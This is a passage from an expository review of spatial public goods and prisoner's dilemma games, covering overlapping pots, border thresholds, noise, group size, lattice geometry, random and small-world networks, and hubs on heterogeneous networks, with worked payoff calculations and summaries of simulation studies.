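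*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) suggests that linear pots are the exception in nature, although most theory and experiments use them. Its examples of non-linear pots include crowdfunding, where a project needs a minimum sum, and growth factors that cancer cells release, whose benefit follows an S-shaped curve. According to *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026), a major reason for modelling groups directly is that each further contributor can add more than the last (synergy) or less (discounting).

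Such pots can change the outcome on a lattice. Perc and colleagues describe simulations with groups of 25 at r/G = 0.6, in which a group benefits only if it has a minimum number of contributors. With a minimum of two, nearly all cooperators benefit but gain little from clustering, so only a moderate share of them survives among the defectors. With a minimum of 17, cooperators lose wherever they are sparse, but the few dense patches that survive the early phase spread until cooperators almost fill the grid.

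Under this transformation, critical temptations from the two-player literature on the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, such as 1.0655, have no equivalent value of r. Any linear pot gives T − R = P − S, because contributing costs the same whatever the partner does. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, P equals S but T is greater than R. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) note in *Cooperation in regular lattices* that writing this game as a pot would require a contribution of zero.

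### Twelve partners with different weights

Flores and colleagues reduce the payoffs from a player's five pots to a single sum by counting how often each other player's contribution reaches the player in question:

- The player's own contribution counts five times, once in each pot.
- A neighbour's contribution counts twice, in the pot that the player hosts and in the one that the neighbour hosts.
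- The contribution of a player diagonally opposite also counts twice, because two of the five hosts are linked to both players.
- The contribution of a player two cells away in a straight line counts once.

The weights add up to 5 + 8 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 25, which is five pots of five members. Let W be the sum of the weights of all the cooperators among these 13 players, including the player itself if it cooperates. A defector then earns rW/5, and a cooperator earns rW/5 − 5. A cooperator out-earns a neighbouring defector when

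r > 25 / (W of the cooperator − W of the defector),

provided that the cooperator's W is the larger. Flores and colleagues write the same condition as r* = 25/(5 + 2ΔN₂ + ΔN₁), where ΔN₂ and ΔN₁ are the differences in the number of cooperating partners of weight 2 and weight 1.

The decomposition into two-player games still holds here. A player in the overlapping-pot game earns exactly what it would from playing the donation game, with b = r/5 and c = (5 − r)/20, twice with each of eight players and once with each of four others. Overlap therefore increases a player's partners from four to twelve, but the player can still copy only its four neighbours. Most of a cooperator's support can now come from players who never share a group with the defector next to it.

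*Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schweitzer et al., 2002) described a similar setup earlier. All five members of a neighbourhood played one another, so some games were between players two steps apart. The paper reported that this may increase cooperation.

### Which side earns more at a border

Suppose cooperators fill one half of the grid and defectors the other half, with a straight border between them. A cooperator at the border has three cooperating neighbours, two cooperating diagonal partners and three cooperating partners two cells away, so its W is 5 + 2 × 5 + 3 = 18. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour, two cooperating diagonal partners and one cooperating partner two cells away, so its W is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The difference is 11, so the cooperator earns more if r is above 25/11, about 2.27.

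A cooperator at the corner of a large square block has two neighbours, one diagonal partner and two partners two cells away that also cooperate, so W = 5 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 13. The defector next to it along one side has W = 5, so the corner cooperator earns more than this defector only if r is above 25/8, or 3.125. At r = 3, the corner cooperator earns 2.8 and the defector earns 3.0, while at the straight border the cooperator earns 5.8 and the adjacent defector earns 4.2.

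The same count applied to other shapes gives a wide range of thresholds:

| Where the two neighbours meet | W of the cooperator | W of the defector | Cooperator earns more if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 18 | 7 | 2.27 |
| Diagonal, staircase-shaped border | 17 | 8 | 2.78 |
| Corner of a large block of cooperators | 13 | 5 | 3.13 |
| Two-by-two block of cooperators among defectors | 11 | 5 | 4.17 |
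| Line of defectors, one cell wide, among cooperators | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| Lone defector among cooperators | 23 | 20 | 8.33 |

The effect of overlap is clearest at the diagonal border. The cooperator and the defector there each have two cooperating neighbours, so if each player earned only from the pot it hosts, the defector would earn more at any r below 5. With overlapping pots, the cooperator also earns from pots hosted by cooperators behind the border, and it earns more than the defector when r is above 2.78.

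### Why the border thresholds are too low

In simulations, cooperators do not survive at r = 2.3, or even at r = 3.2. Each threshold in the table applies to one border shape, and borders change shape when players revise their strategies one at a time.

Without noise, a player copies the neighbour it draws only if that neighbour earns more. At a straight border with r = 3.5, a defector that draws the cooperator across the border therefore switches. This new cooperator has defectors on three sides, and with W = 12 it earns 3.4. The defectors to its left and right each touch two cooperators, the newcomer and the one across the border, and with W = 9 they earn 6.3. The newcomer would earn less than they do at any r below 25/3, so it reverts if it draws either of them. Each of these defectors would in turn switch if it drew the cooperator across the border, which earns 9. The newcomer draws one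 of its two side neighbours half of the time, and each side neighbour draws the cooperator across the border a quarter of the time. It is therefore equally likely that the newcomer reverts first and that one of its neighbours joins it first. The border advances much less steadily than one would expect from comparing 18 with 7.

Small clusters of cooperators survive less easily than large ones. A two-by-two block shrinks at r = 4, where each cooperator in it earns 3.8 and the defectors beside it earn 4. A three-by-three block, whose corners have W = 13, can grow at the same r. Cooperators therefore need to start with some fairly large blocks or form them by chance.

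Defectors, by contrast, do best when they are few. Deep inside a block of defectors they earn nothing, but in a line one cell wide each defector has cooperators on both sides and earns more than those cooperators at any r below 5. If the line becomes two cells wide, each defector's W drops from 14 to 8, and the cooperators beside it earn more than the defectors once r exceeds 2.5. For r between about 3 and 5, large blocks of cooperators can spread among defectors while thin lines of defectors spread among cooperators, which is why the two coexist over such a wide range.

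Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, simulated this noise-free game for 2,000 generations with 90,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. A player adopted the strategy of a random neighbour if that neighbour earned more, and ties went to cooperation. As r rose, the share of cooperators stayed flat between jumps at 25/7 (about 3.57), 25/6, 5 and 25/3, because a change in r matters only when it reverses the order of two players' earnings somewhere on the grid. The jump at 25/7 depends on the comparison between a cooperator with W = 16 and a defector with W = 9. Flores and colleagues use another method and find that the threshold for all cooperators on the edge of a cluster to invade is r/G = 5/7, which is also r = 25/7.

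The last jump, at r = 25/3, lies well above r = 5, the value beyond which a player earns more by contributing than by defecting. Defectors persist between these two values because players compare their earnings with their neighbours', not with what they could have earned by contributing. At r = 6, a lone defector among cooperators earns 24. It would earn 25 by cooperating, but its defection reduces each neighbour's earnings to 22.6, so they copy it.

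### Simulated thresholds with one pot and with five

Szabó and Hauert found a critical r of 4.526 at K = 0.1 for a game in which players earn only from the pot they host. This is a two-player game with four neighbours, written in different notation. Their paper is mainly about the option to abstain, but this figure applies when everybody must take part. As r falls towards 4.526, the share of cooperators shrinks in proportion to (r − 4.526) to the power 0.55, the directed percolation pattern also seen in the two-player game near its thresholds.

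Szabó and Hauert describe the single pot as a simplification that causes only minor changes, which is hard to accept for the critical r. With all five pots counted, *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives r = 3.74 for the survival of cooperators at an intermediate strength of selection, and r = 5.49 for the disappearance of defectors. In units of r/G, the survival threshold drops from about 0.91 with one pot to 0.75 with five. Szabó and Hauert's small charge for switching strategy may account for part of the difference. But Flores and colleagues used the same copying rule and no such charge in both versions, and they also found generally more cooperation with overlapping pots at the same r/G. Cooperation does especially badly in their one-pot game on the four-neighbour lattice when noise is almost absent (K = 0.001), where cooperators die out at every r below 5.

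An approximation that tracks only pairs of neighbours also differs greatly from simulation. It puts Szabó and Hauert's threshold at 2.694, while simulation gives 4.526. At r = 2.7 in the one-pot game, a cooperator earns more along straight borders and at corners. But as in the overlapping game, the outcome depends on the larger arrangements that contain these favourable pairs.

### Noise

In two-player games on the square lattice, moderate noise helps cooperators most. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, tested whether this holds for groups. They compared pots shared by two linked players (G = 2) with the usual overlapping pots of five, on lattices of 400 × 400 to 1600 × 1600 players, for up to 100,000 Monte Carlo steps. Larger groups involve larger sums of money, so they first divided both r and K by G.

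With pots of two, the r that cooperators need is lowest at an intermediate noise level K and rises to the well-mixed value, r = G, as K goes to zero or becomes very large. With pots of five, the required r falls steadily as K goes to zero, so cooperators do best with almost no noise. The same pattern appears on a lattice where everyone has three neighbours, with pots of two and four, and on random regular networks with four links per player. On the triangular lattice, where everyone has six neighbours and the links form triangles throughout, cooperators do best with almost no noise even with pots of two, as they do with pots of seven.

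Szolnoki and colleagues explain this by indirect links. Two players who are not neighbours but share a pot affect each other's earnings, so the square lattice behaves as if it had triangles. The border sums are consistent with this. With pots of two, a cooperator at a diagonal border always earns less than the defector facing it, so without noise the defector wins every comparison between them. With pots of five, the cooperator earns more than the defector once r reaches 2.78, so cooperators there gain much less from errors in copying.

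Perc and colleagues conclude more broadly from this work that differences between lattices "become void" in group games. The simulations support this for how cooperation depends on noise, but the amount of cooperation at a given r/G still differs between lattices.

### Group size

Hauert and Szabó simulated groups of different sizes on square and honeycomb lattices and concluded that cooperation becomes harder to establish as groups grow. In their terminology the honeycomb lattice has six neighbours per player, whereas the honeycomb lattice of later papers has three. The "square" version of their two-player game uses eight neighbours. A player compared its score with that of a random neighbour and switched to a better-performing strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Grids had 200 × 200 players, and 80 per cent started as cooperators. The last two columns below divide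 their thresholds by the group size:

| Group size | Neighbours | Cooperators survive above r | Defectors vanish above r | First threshold, r/G | Second threshold, r/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.675 | 1.8 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.735 | 1.9375 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 6 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 8 | 3.265 | 4.725 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The effect of group size on cooperation depends on what stays fixed as the group grows. If the multiplication factor r is fixed, as when a sum of money is multiplied by the same factor however many people share it, adding members dilutes each contributor's return and makes cooperation harder. If each contributor's own return per unit, r/G, is fixed, as with a lighthouse that serves any number of ships, larger groups make cooperation easier. In groups of nine, cooperators survive when each unit returns only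 0.36 to its contributor.

The threshold of 2.4 for groups of five is far below the 4.526 that the same two authors found a year earlier with a different model. In the later model, players keep a running score from successive pots, including those that neighbours started, and reset it when they switch strategy. They also never copy a neighbour that earns less. The table is therefore useful for comparing group sizes, but much less so for comparison with papers that use the Fermi rule.

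Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, varied group size on the square lattice. The review by Perc and colleagues reports that even very large groups did not make the lattice behave like a well-mixed population. Very large groups can help cooperators, who can collect much of their income away from the defectors they directly compete with. In a run with groups of 301, compact clusters of cooperators outperformed defectors even at very small r. But as defectors became rare, each remaining one drew on many large, well-filled pots. Their earnings jumped and they invaded clusters that had looked unbeatable, which limits how much large groups can help cooperators.

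### Number of neighbours and type of lattice

On most lattices, group size increases with the number of neighbours, because each group contains a player and all its neighbours. Flores and colleagues compared seven lattices with K = 0.1, about 10,000 players on most of them, 100,000 Monte Carlo steps and 100 runs per setting. Among the two-dimensional lattices, cooperation at a given r/G rose with the number of neighbours, from three on the honeycomb lattice to eight on the square lattice with diagonal links. The cubic lattice and its four-dimensional counterpart did not follow this order, so the number of neighbours alone does not explain the differences in cooperation.

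Hauert (2005), in the interactive online tutorial *Public goods games*, ran simulations that varied the number of neighbours while keeping groups at four players and r at 3.4. Each player drew its three partners at random from its neighbours. About 28 per cent of players cooperated with eight neighbours on the square lattice, about 65 per cent with either six neighbours on a hexagonal lattice or four on the square lattice, and 78 per cent with three neighbours, where everyone plays with all of them every time. More neighbours did not help cooperation and often hurt it, because the random choice of partners acts as noise. This suggests that the gains in Flores and colleagues' comparison come mainly from the larger shared pots, although the two sets of simulations also differ in how players collect their earnings.

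The kagome lattice allows a cleaner test of whether triangles help cooperation. It has triangles, but like the square lattice it has four neighbours per player and groups of five. Flores and colleagues found more cooperation on the kagome lattice when players earned only from their own pot, but more on the square lattice when they earned from all five pots. With five pots, the weights total 25 on both lattices but are distributed differently. On the kagome lattice, each of the four neighbours counts three times and eight more distant players count once each, while on the square lattice eight players count twice. A higher clustering coefficient makes a player's income depend more on its immediate neighbours, which can help or hurt cooperation.

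It helps when cooperators are rare. Flores and colleagues placed one cluster of cooperators in a grid of defectors at r/G = 0.8 with almost no noise, and repeated this 1,000 times for each cluster size. They added players around a central cooperator, starting with those of the highest weight. The results were:

- With up to two companions, the central cooperator and its cluster always died out on both lattices.
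- With three to five companions, cooperators died out more often on the square lattice.
- With six to twelve, they died out more often on the kagome lattice.

Cooperators needed a larger initial cluster to survive on the square lattice than on the kagome lattice, but where they survived, they made up more of the final population, about 54 per cent compared with 22 per cent. These shares did not depend on the size of the initial cluster.

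The starting share of cooperators matters for the same reason. When half of the players start as cooperators, a 100 × 100 grid contains on average about 20 three-by-three blocks made up entirely of cooperators. When 10 per cent do, the expected number is about 0.00001. From a random start with 10 per cent cooperators, Flores and colleagues found that cooperation could not survive on the square lattice, although it could on the kagome lattice. The standard figure of r = 3.74 therefore applies to whether cooperation can last once it is common, not to whether a few cooperators scattered among defectors could start it.

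### What the approximate master equations add

Nearly all of these thresholds come from simulation. Takiguchi and Nemoto instead write equations for how the population changes. They sort players by strategy and by number of cooperating neighbours, from 0 to 4, which gives ten categories. For each category, an equation describes how players enter and leave it when they or one of their neighbours switches strategy. This keeps more information than tracking only pairs of neighbours.

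Their main model has one pot per player, and an appendix adds the overlapping pots. In the overlapping version without noise, the equations show that the outcome can change only at r = 25/n, where n is a whole number. The weights give the same values, which include all of Alfaro and Sanjuán's jumps. When noise is very strong, the boundary between all cooperators and all defectors lies at exactly r = 5, the well-mixed value, and the range in which both survive disappears.

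Szolnoki and colleagues had reported from simulations that cooperators take over completely at K = 0 and r between 25/4 and 25/3. Using their equations, Takiguchi and Nemoto argue that defectors last much longer. A neighbour copies a lone defector, but the resulting pair earns less than the cooperators around it, so one of the two switches back. As in Szabó and Tőke's two-player game, such defectors wander and merge when they meet. Their number falls in proportion to 1/time, until one wandering group is left on a finite network. On an infinite network without loops, they never disappear. A simulation that stops too early, or that treats a very small share of defectors as zero, will wrongly show that only cooperators remain.

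This argument assumes a random regular network so large that short loops are negligible. The square lattice has many loops of four, which change the count slightly. The cooperators alongside a pair of defectors have both of them as partners of weight 2, so they earn less than the defectors until r reaches 25/3. A pair can therefore also grow sideways into a group of three before it shrinks. Takiguchi and Nemoto checked their results by simulation on random networks and describe them as mostly consistent with earlier simulations on square lattices.

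Loops greatly affect the one-pot game. Without noise, cooperators survive from r = 2.5 in both the equations and the simulations on random regular networks. On the square lattice, with the same four neighbours and groups of five, Flores and colleagues found no surviving cooperators below r = 5.

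## Irregular links with equal numbers of neighbours

Unlike a square lattice, a scale-free network has links that are not limited to nearby players, and its players have very unequal numbers of neighbours. A random regular network, where everyone has as many neighbours as on the lattice, differs from the lattice only in the first way.

A well-mixed population is a poor control for testing the effect of layout, because lattice players also have few and permanent partners, which could help cooperators whatever the layout. Cohen and colleagues found that random networks gave cooperators the same benefit as a lattice, and concluded that the benefit came from permanent partners. Ifti and colleagues concluded that it came from clustering, meaning triangles of mutually linked players. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* attributes this disagreement to the lattices they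 used. Cohen's had four neighbours per player and therefore no triangles, while Ifti's had eight and many triangles.

### Eight neighbours: blocks on the grid, stars on the random network

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, compared a 100 × 100 grid with a random regular network of 10,000 players. Everyone had eight neighbours in both, so this grid is not the four-neighbour lattice. The payoffs and the copying rule were Nowak and May's, without the game against oneself. Half the players started as cooperators, and each setting had 1,000 runs of 100 steps. These are the shares of cooperators at the end:

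| Temptation T | Grid | Random regular network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 1.45 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.003 |
| 1.60 | 0.43 | 0.002 |
| 1.65 | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| 1.67 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |
| 2.00 | 0.000008 | 0.0003 |

Cooperation starts to fall at a much lower T on the random network than on the grid. A lone defector among cooperators earns 8T, so all eight of its neighbours copy it. On the random network these eight have almost no links to each other, so each still has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 7T. The cooperators beyond them have neighbours who earn 8, so defection keeps spreading if 7T is more than 8, or T is above about 1.14. On the grid, links form triangles, so many of the eight are also neighbours of each other. The nine defectors form a square, and even those at its corners have only five cooperating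 neighbours. Defection therefore keeps spreading only if 5T is more than 8, or T is above 1.6.

The grid also lets small groups of cooperators grow. In a three-by-three block of cooperators among defectors, the centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8, those in the middle of a side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. The defectors opposite the middle of a side have three cooperating neighbours and earn 3T, the most of any defector. The centre is not one of their neighbours, so their highest-earning cooperating neighbour earns 5. They therefore switch to cooperation if T is below 5/3.

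When T exceeds 5/3, the block stops growing but does not shrink. The other cooperators in the block all touch its centre, which earns 8, so they have no reason to copy a defector that earns 3T until T exceeds 8/3. Segovia-Martin found that above T = 5/3, cooperators survived only in solid rectangles at least three cells on each side.

Such rectangles are rare. A random start contains about 20 three-by-three blocks, but only 0.23 groups per run survived at T = 1.67. Cooperators near the other blocks destroy them by raising the payoffs of the defectors around them. The defector opposite the middle of a block's side has five neighbours outside the block. If two of them cooperate, it earns 5T, or 8.35, more than the cooperator at the block's centre, and the block members next to it defect. If each of the five cooperates with probability one half, the chance that at least two do is 81 per cent.

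On the random network, a player's eight neighbours are hardly ever neighbours of each other, so a block cannot form. Cooperators can instead form a star, in which one cooperator in the middle has eight cooperating neighbours. The middle player earns 8. Each outer player earns only 1, but it is linked to the middle player, so it keeps cooperating as long as any outside defector next to it earns less than 8. If that defector has no other cooperating neighbours, it earns T, so the star is stable up to T = 8.

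The star cannot grow, however. A defector next to it earns T, while the outer cooperator beside that defector earns 1, so the defector keeps defecting at any T above 1. Large clusters without loops cannot grow either, because each of their outermost members has only one cooperating neighbour. The edge of a block earns more because of triangles. According to Kuperman and Risau-Gusman, a star on a random network can still grow if two of its outer players happen to be linked to each other or to a second star, since each then earns 2. They estimate that a given star has about a 2 per cent chance of containing a link between its own outer players when there are 10,000 players with eight neighbours each.

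A star also has to be complete before other cooperators interfere. If m of the middle player's neighbours cooperate, a defecting neighbour with q cooperating neighbours of its own joins the star only if m is greater than qT. At T = 1.6, a defector with q = 2 therefore joins a middle player with five cooperating neighbours, because 5 is greater than 3.2, although Segovia-Martin writes that the middle player fails from this value of T. Between T = 1.6 and T = 1.95, an average of one to three stable groups survived per run, mostly single stars or pairs of joined stars. Above T = 5/3, these groups leave the random network with more cooperators than the grid, though 0.004 is only about 40 players in 10,000.

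Segovia-Martin attributes the collapse of cooperation on the grid to a shortage of growing clusters, not to blocks losing the ability to grow. This fits the fall from 0.88 to 0.21, during which three-by-three blocks can still expand, although defectors at corners also begin to advance at T = 1.6. It does not fit the final fall from 0.21 to 0.0002, which happens exactly where blocks stop growing. The figures for T between 1.60 and 1.66 also come from runs that had not settled, with about 60 clusters per run still changing at the end.

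### Four neighbours: the grid's advantage disappears

By the same calculation, the grid has no advantage when each player has four neighbours. The threshold for a lone defector to spread is T = 4/3 on both the lattice and the random network, because each neighbour that copies the defector touches three cooperators. In the simulations of *Effect of spatial structure*, where players copied their best neighbour, the boundaries between outcomes were in the same places on both networks.

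The amount of cooperation between those boundaries can still differ. In Kuperman and Risau-Gusman's simulations that started with half the players cooperating, the four-neighbour lattice ended with much more cooperation than the random network, although neither has triangles. They suggest two causes, the lattice's loops of four players and the much shorter distances between players on the random network, but do not decide between them.

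When copying is noisy, cooperators survive higher temptations to defect on the random network than on the lattice. In *Cooperation in noisy case*, Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki simulated the weak two-player game under the Fermi rule with 40,000 to 4 million players, each with four neighbours. On the random network, as on the lattice, cooperators do best at moderate noise, with the peak at K of about 0.37.

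Vukov and colleagues attribute the difference to loops. With some noise, a defector occasionally copies a cooperator who earns less, which adds a branch to the cooperators' cluster. On a lattice, the branches soon come close to each other, and a defector between two of them exploits the cooperators on both sides. On a random network, the branches lead away from each other.

To test whether triangles help when the loops are gone, Vukov and colleagues built a second random network in which every player belongs to two triangles and the triangles join at random. Suppose one triangle cooperates and everyone else defects. Its members earn 2 each, and a neighbouring defector earns b. If one such defector switches, the other defector in the same triangle has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, while their shared cooperating neighbour earns 3. If b is below 3/2, the second defector also switches,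 and cooperation spreads to another triangle.

At low noise, this network supported cooperators better than the square lattice, the plain random network or the kagome lattice, which has the same triangles arranged on a plane. When the noise level K was above about 0.4, the plain random network, which has neither triangles nor short loops, did best. The square lattice was not the best at any noise level.

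### Rewiring a few links

Small-world networks lie between the two extremes. The usual way of building them leaves some players with more neighbours than others, so studies that aim to isolate the effect of geometry swap ends between pairs of links, which keeps each player's number of neighbours the same.

In *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks* (2003), Masuda and Aihara moved links among 3,600 players with eight neighbours each, starting from a ring and from a 60 × 60 grid. Players met in the weak two-player game and copied their highest-scoring neighbour. Nearly everyone cooperated when the temptation b was small and defected when it was large, however many links had moved. For b between roughly 1.3 and 2.3, cooperation fell as the share of moved links rose.

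Shortcuts sped up convergence. The average distance between two players is about 225 steps on the unaltered ring and about 4 on a fully random network. At b = 1.7, starting from half cooperators, a lightly rewired network reached its final state much sooner than the ring or the grid, with only slightly fewer cooperators. Masuda and Aihara call the small world optimal because they favour quick convergence to many cooperators, but the unaltered ring and grid end with more cooperators. Shortcuts speed up the spread of defection just as much, as their runs at b = 3 show.

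*Effect of spatial structure* tested four update rules on a grid with eight neighbours and a rewiring probability of 0.01. The final outcomes were almost identical to those on the original grid, and the population settled faster. So little rewiring leaves most triangles intact, so the similar outcomes are consistent with the view that triangles produce the grid's advantage.

Rewiring disrupts cooperation more easily on a ring than on a grid. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found that a very small amount of rewiring sharply reduced cooperation on rings. A cluster of cooperators on a ring has only two ends, however large it becomes, so a few moved links at each end can stop it from growing. On a grid, a cluster can expand around an obstacle.

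### Repeated group games on rewired grids

Chiong and Kirley, in *Iterated N-Player Games on Small-World Networks* (2011), brought rewiring to the N-person game, but with players who remember earlier rounds. Their 900 agents sat on a 30 × 30 grid, and each played 25 rounds with the same four others, drawn from its eight neighbours. An agent's strategy prescribed a move for every possible history of the last three rounds, including how many members of the group had cooperated. The less successful half of the agents could then recombine their strategies with those of neighbours, and strategies also mutated at random. Each run lasted 500 generations, with 100 runs per setting.

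Chiong and Kirley varied the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its benefit and compared each rewired network with the unaltered grid:

| Cost-to-benefit ratio | Compared with the unaltered grid |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | Less cooperation at every rewiring probability tested |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | No significant difference at a probability of 0.1, less cooperation at 0.3 and above |
| 0.4 | Less cooperation at 0.9 only |
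| 0.5 | No significant difference |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | More cooperation at 0.1, no significant difference at 0.3 and above |

Lattice-like neighbourhoods thus produced more cooperation at low cost-to-benefit ratios, and light rewiring helped at high ones. Chiong and Kirley suggest that shortcuts let isolated clusters of cooperators connect with clusters elsewhere. Heavier rewiring brought no significant gain at any ratio, and cooperation became very low when they moved all of an agent's links at once.

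The grid's clearest advantage in the table is at ratios of 0 and 0.1, where there is no dilemma because a contributor in a group of five gets back more from its own contribution than it puts in. At high ratios, cooperation was scarce on all the networks, so light rewiring raised it from a low level. Because these agents can answer defection with defection, the results reflect both spatial reciprocity and ordinary reciprocity between players who meet again.

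### Group games with four random neighbours

The closest comparison for the common-pot game uses four neighbours, groups of five and players without memory. On a large random regular network, a player has 16 partners instead of the lattice's 12. It shares two pots with each of its four neighbours and one with each of their 12 other neighbours. On both networks, the numbers of pots shared with each partner, plus the player's own five pots, add up to 25.

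Shared pots also remove an obstacle that stops stars from growing in the two-player game. A star here is a cooperator and its four cooperating neighbours, surrounded by defectors on a network without short loops. An outer cooperator's payoff gives weight 5 to its own contribution, 2 to the middle player's and 1 to each of the other three outer players', for a total of 10. The payoff of a defector next to it gives weight 2 to the outer cooperator's contribution and 1 to the middle player's, for a total of 3. The cooperator earns more if r is above 25/7, or about 3.57. The star can therefore start to grow at r well below 5, although new cooperators are vulnerable until others join them.

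When players' payoffs include all five pots, the simulated thresholds for cooperators to survive are nearly equal, at r = 3.74 on the square lattice and 3.75 on random regular networks. The two values come from separate studies, so the 0.01 difference means little, but a large effect of geometry would still be visible.

The evidence is less settled when each player earns only from its own pot. Takiguchi and Nemoto found a noise-free threshold of r = 2.5 on the random network, against 5 on the lattice. This difference would mean that loops have a large effect, but the threshold on the random network conflicts with the result of Vukov and colleagues. Without noise, only the order of two neighbours' earnings matters. In the one-pot game with r between 2.5 and 5, a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector exactly when it has more cooperating neighbours, and the same is true in the weak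 two-player game with b between 1 and 3/2. The two games should therefore develop identically, yet Vukov and colleagues found that cooperators disappear at every b above 1 as noise goes to zero.

The difference may come from the simulations. Vukov and colleagues report that at low noise their results depended on the size of the network, which they attribute to small loops. They used up to 4 million players and sampled for up to a million Monte Carlo steps, whereas Takiguchi and Nemoto used 100,000 players and, in this range of r, 5,000 steps. Takiguchi and Nemoto's simulations also show a sharp boundary near r = 4 at low noise that their equations do not reproduce. The threshold of 2.5 is therefore weak evidence that the lattice's loops hinder cooperation so much.

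Geometry by itself helps cooperators mainly through triangles and when players copy their best neighbour. The four-neighbour lattice has no triangles, and in the noisy two-player game its loops leave cooperators slightly worse off than random links would. In the usual game with five overlapping pots, cooperators survive under almost the same conditions on a grid as with random links. If a scale-free network with the same average number of neighbours gives a very different result, the difference is unlikely to come from losing the grid.

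## Hubs and the spread of cooperation

On the grids and random regular networks compared so far, every player has the same number of neighbours, so a cooperator can earn more than a neighbouring defector only by having more cooperating neighbours. On a network with unequal degrees, a cooperator can also do so by playing more games. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, compare a cooperator with N₁ neighbours and a defector with N₂, each with the same number D of defecting neighbours. With R = 1 and P = 0, the cooperator earns N₁ − D + S·D and the defector earns T(N₂ − D). If both have four neighbours, two of them defectors, then at T = 1.5 and S = 0 the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 3. If the cooperator instead has 20 neighbours, two of them defectors, it earns 18.

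However, a defector with the same 20 neighbours would earn 27. Having many links raises the earnings of both cooperators and defectors, and cooperation gains an advantage only after the neighbours start to copy the hub.

### How a defecting hub loses its income

In the weak two-player game with a temptation of b = 1.5, a hub with 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 37.5 if it defects and 25 if it cooperates. A player with four links can earn at most 6, so almost any neighbour that compares itself with the hub has a reason to copy it, whichever strategy the hub plays.

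A defecting hub's payoff falls as its neighbours copy it, to 15 when only ten of them still cooperate and to zero when none do. Pacheco (2009), in the talk slides *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action*, calls defectors "victims of their own success". When neighbours copy a cooperating hub, its payoff rises, reaching 50 when all of them cooperate. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, note that this positive feedback does not operate for defecting hubs.

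Once a defecting hub has become poor, it can copy a cooperating neighbour who earns more. It then needs a few cooperating neighbours to remain a cooperator. If it has only one, it earns 1, while each defecting neighbour with no other cooperator nearby earns 1.5 from the hub. If it has two, it earns 2, and those defectors begin to copy it.

The update rule in most of these studies gives the hub time to find such neighbours. The probability of copying a richer neighbour is the difference in earnings divided by the larger of the two degrees and by the spread of the payoffs, here 1.5. If a hub with 50 neighbours earns 1 and draws a defector who earns 1.5, it switches with a probability of 0.5/(50 × 1.5), or less than 1 per cent. A neighbour earning 1.5 that draws a hub earning 25 switches with a probability of 31 per cent. Poncela and colleagues mention that the rule slows changes at hubs as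 a side effect.

### A star in which every game costs the same

The same process can be worked out exactly for the common-pot game on a star, where each of h leaves is linked only to a central hub. The hub belongs to its own group of h + 1 members and to a group of two with each leaf, which makes h + 1 groups in all. Each leaf belongs to two groups. *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) distinguishes two ways of setting the cost of cooperation. With a fixed cost per game, a cooperator contributes c to each of its groups, for a total of (h + 1)c from the hub or 2c from a leaf.

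If everybody cooperates, every member gains (r − 1)c from each group, so the hub earns (h + 1)(r − 1)c and each leaf earns 2(r − 1)c. If the hub defects while the leaves cooperate, it earns rhc/(h + 1) from its own group and rc/2 from each pair. Defecting earns the hub more in total than cooperating when r is below 2(h + 1)²/(h² + h + 2), which is slightly above 2 for large stars.

For a star with nine leaves, c = 1 and r = 1.6, each unit contributed returns 0.8 to the contributor in a pair and 0.16 in the hub's group of ten. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own earnings in every group. The earnings depend on how many leaves cooperate:

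| Cooperating leaves | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting hub earns | 0 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 4.80 | 6.72 | 8.64 |
| Cooperating hub earns | −2.64 | −0.72 | 1.20 | 2.16 | 4.08 | 6.00 |
| Defecting leaf of a cooperating hub earns | 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 2.08 | – |

A defecting hub always earns 2.64 more than a cooperating hub with the same number of cooperating leaves, but its leaves do not keep cooperating. Each cooperating leaf earns at most 0.24 and can copy only the hub, so the leaves switch to defection one after another, and the hub's earnings fall from 8.64 to 0.

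A cooperating hub spreads cooperation to its defecting leaves if it earns more than they do, which here requires at least five cooperating leaves. With four or fewer, the defecting leaves earn more, and the hub will copy one of them. In general, a cooperating hub with h leaves, m of which cooperate, earns more than its defecting leaves if r is above 2(h + 1)/(h + m − 1). From a random start with half the players cooperating, a cooperating hub with nine leaves has five or more cooperating leaves exactly half of the time.

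On an isolated star, a defecting hub never switches to cooperation, because no leaf ever earns more than it does. A low payoff can make the hub switch only if it is also linked to a cooperator outside the star.

### One contribution split among all groups

The alternative is a fixed cost per person, where a cooperator contributes c in total, divided equally among its groups. For example, a volunteer who splits one free evening a week among several associations has a fixed cost per person. A fee that an association charges each member is a fixed cost per game. According to Pacheco's slides, real situations fall somewhere between the two.

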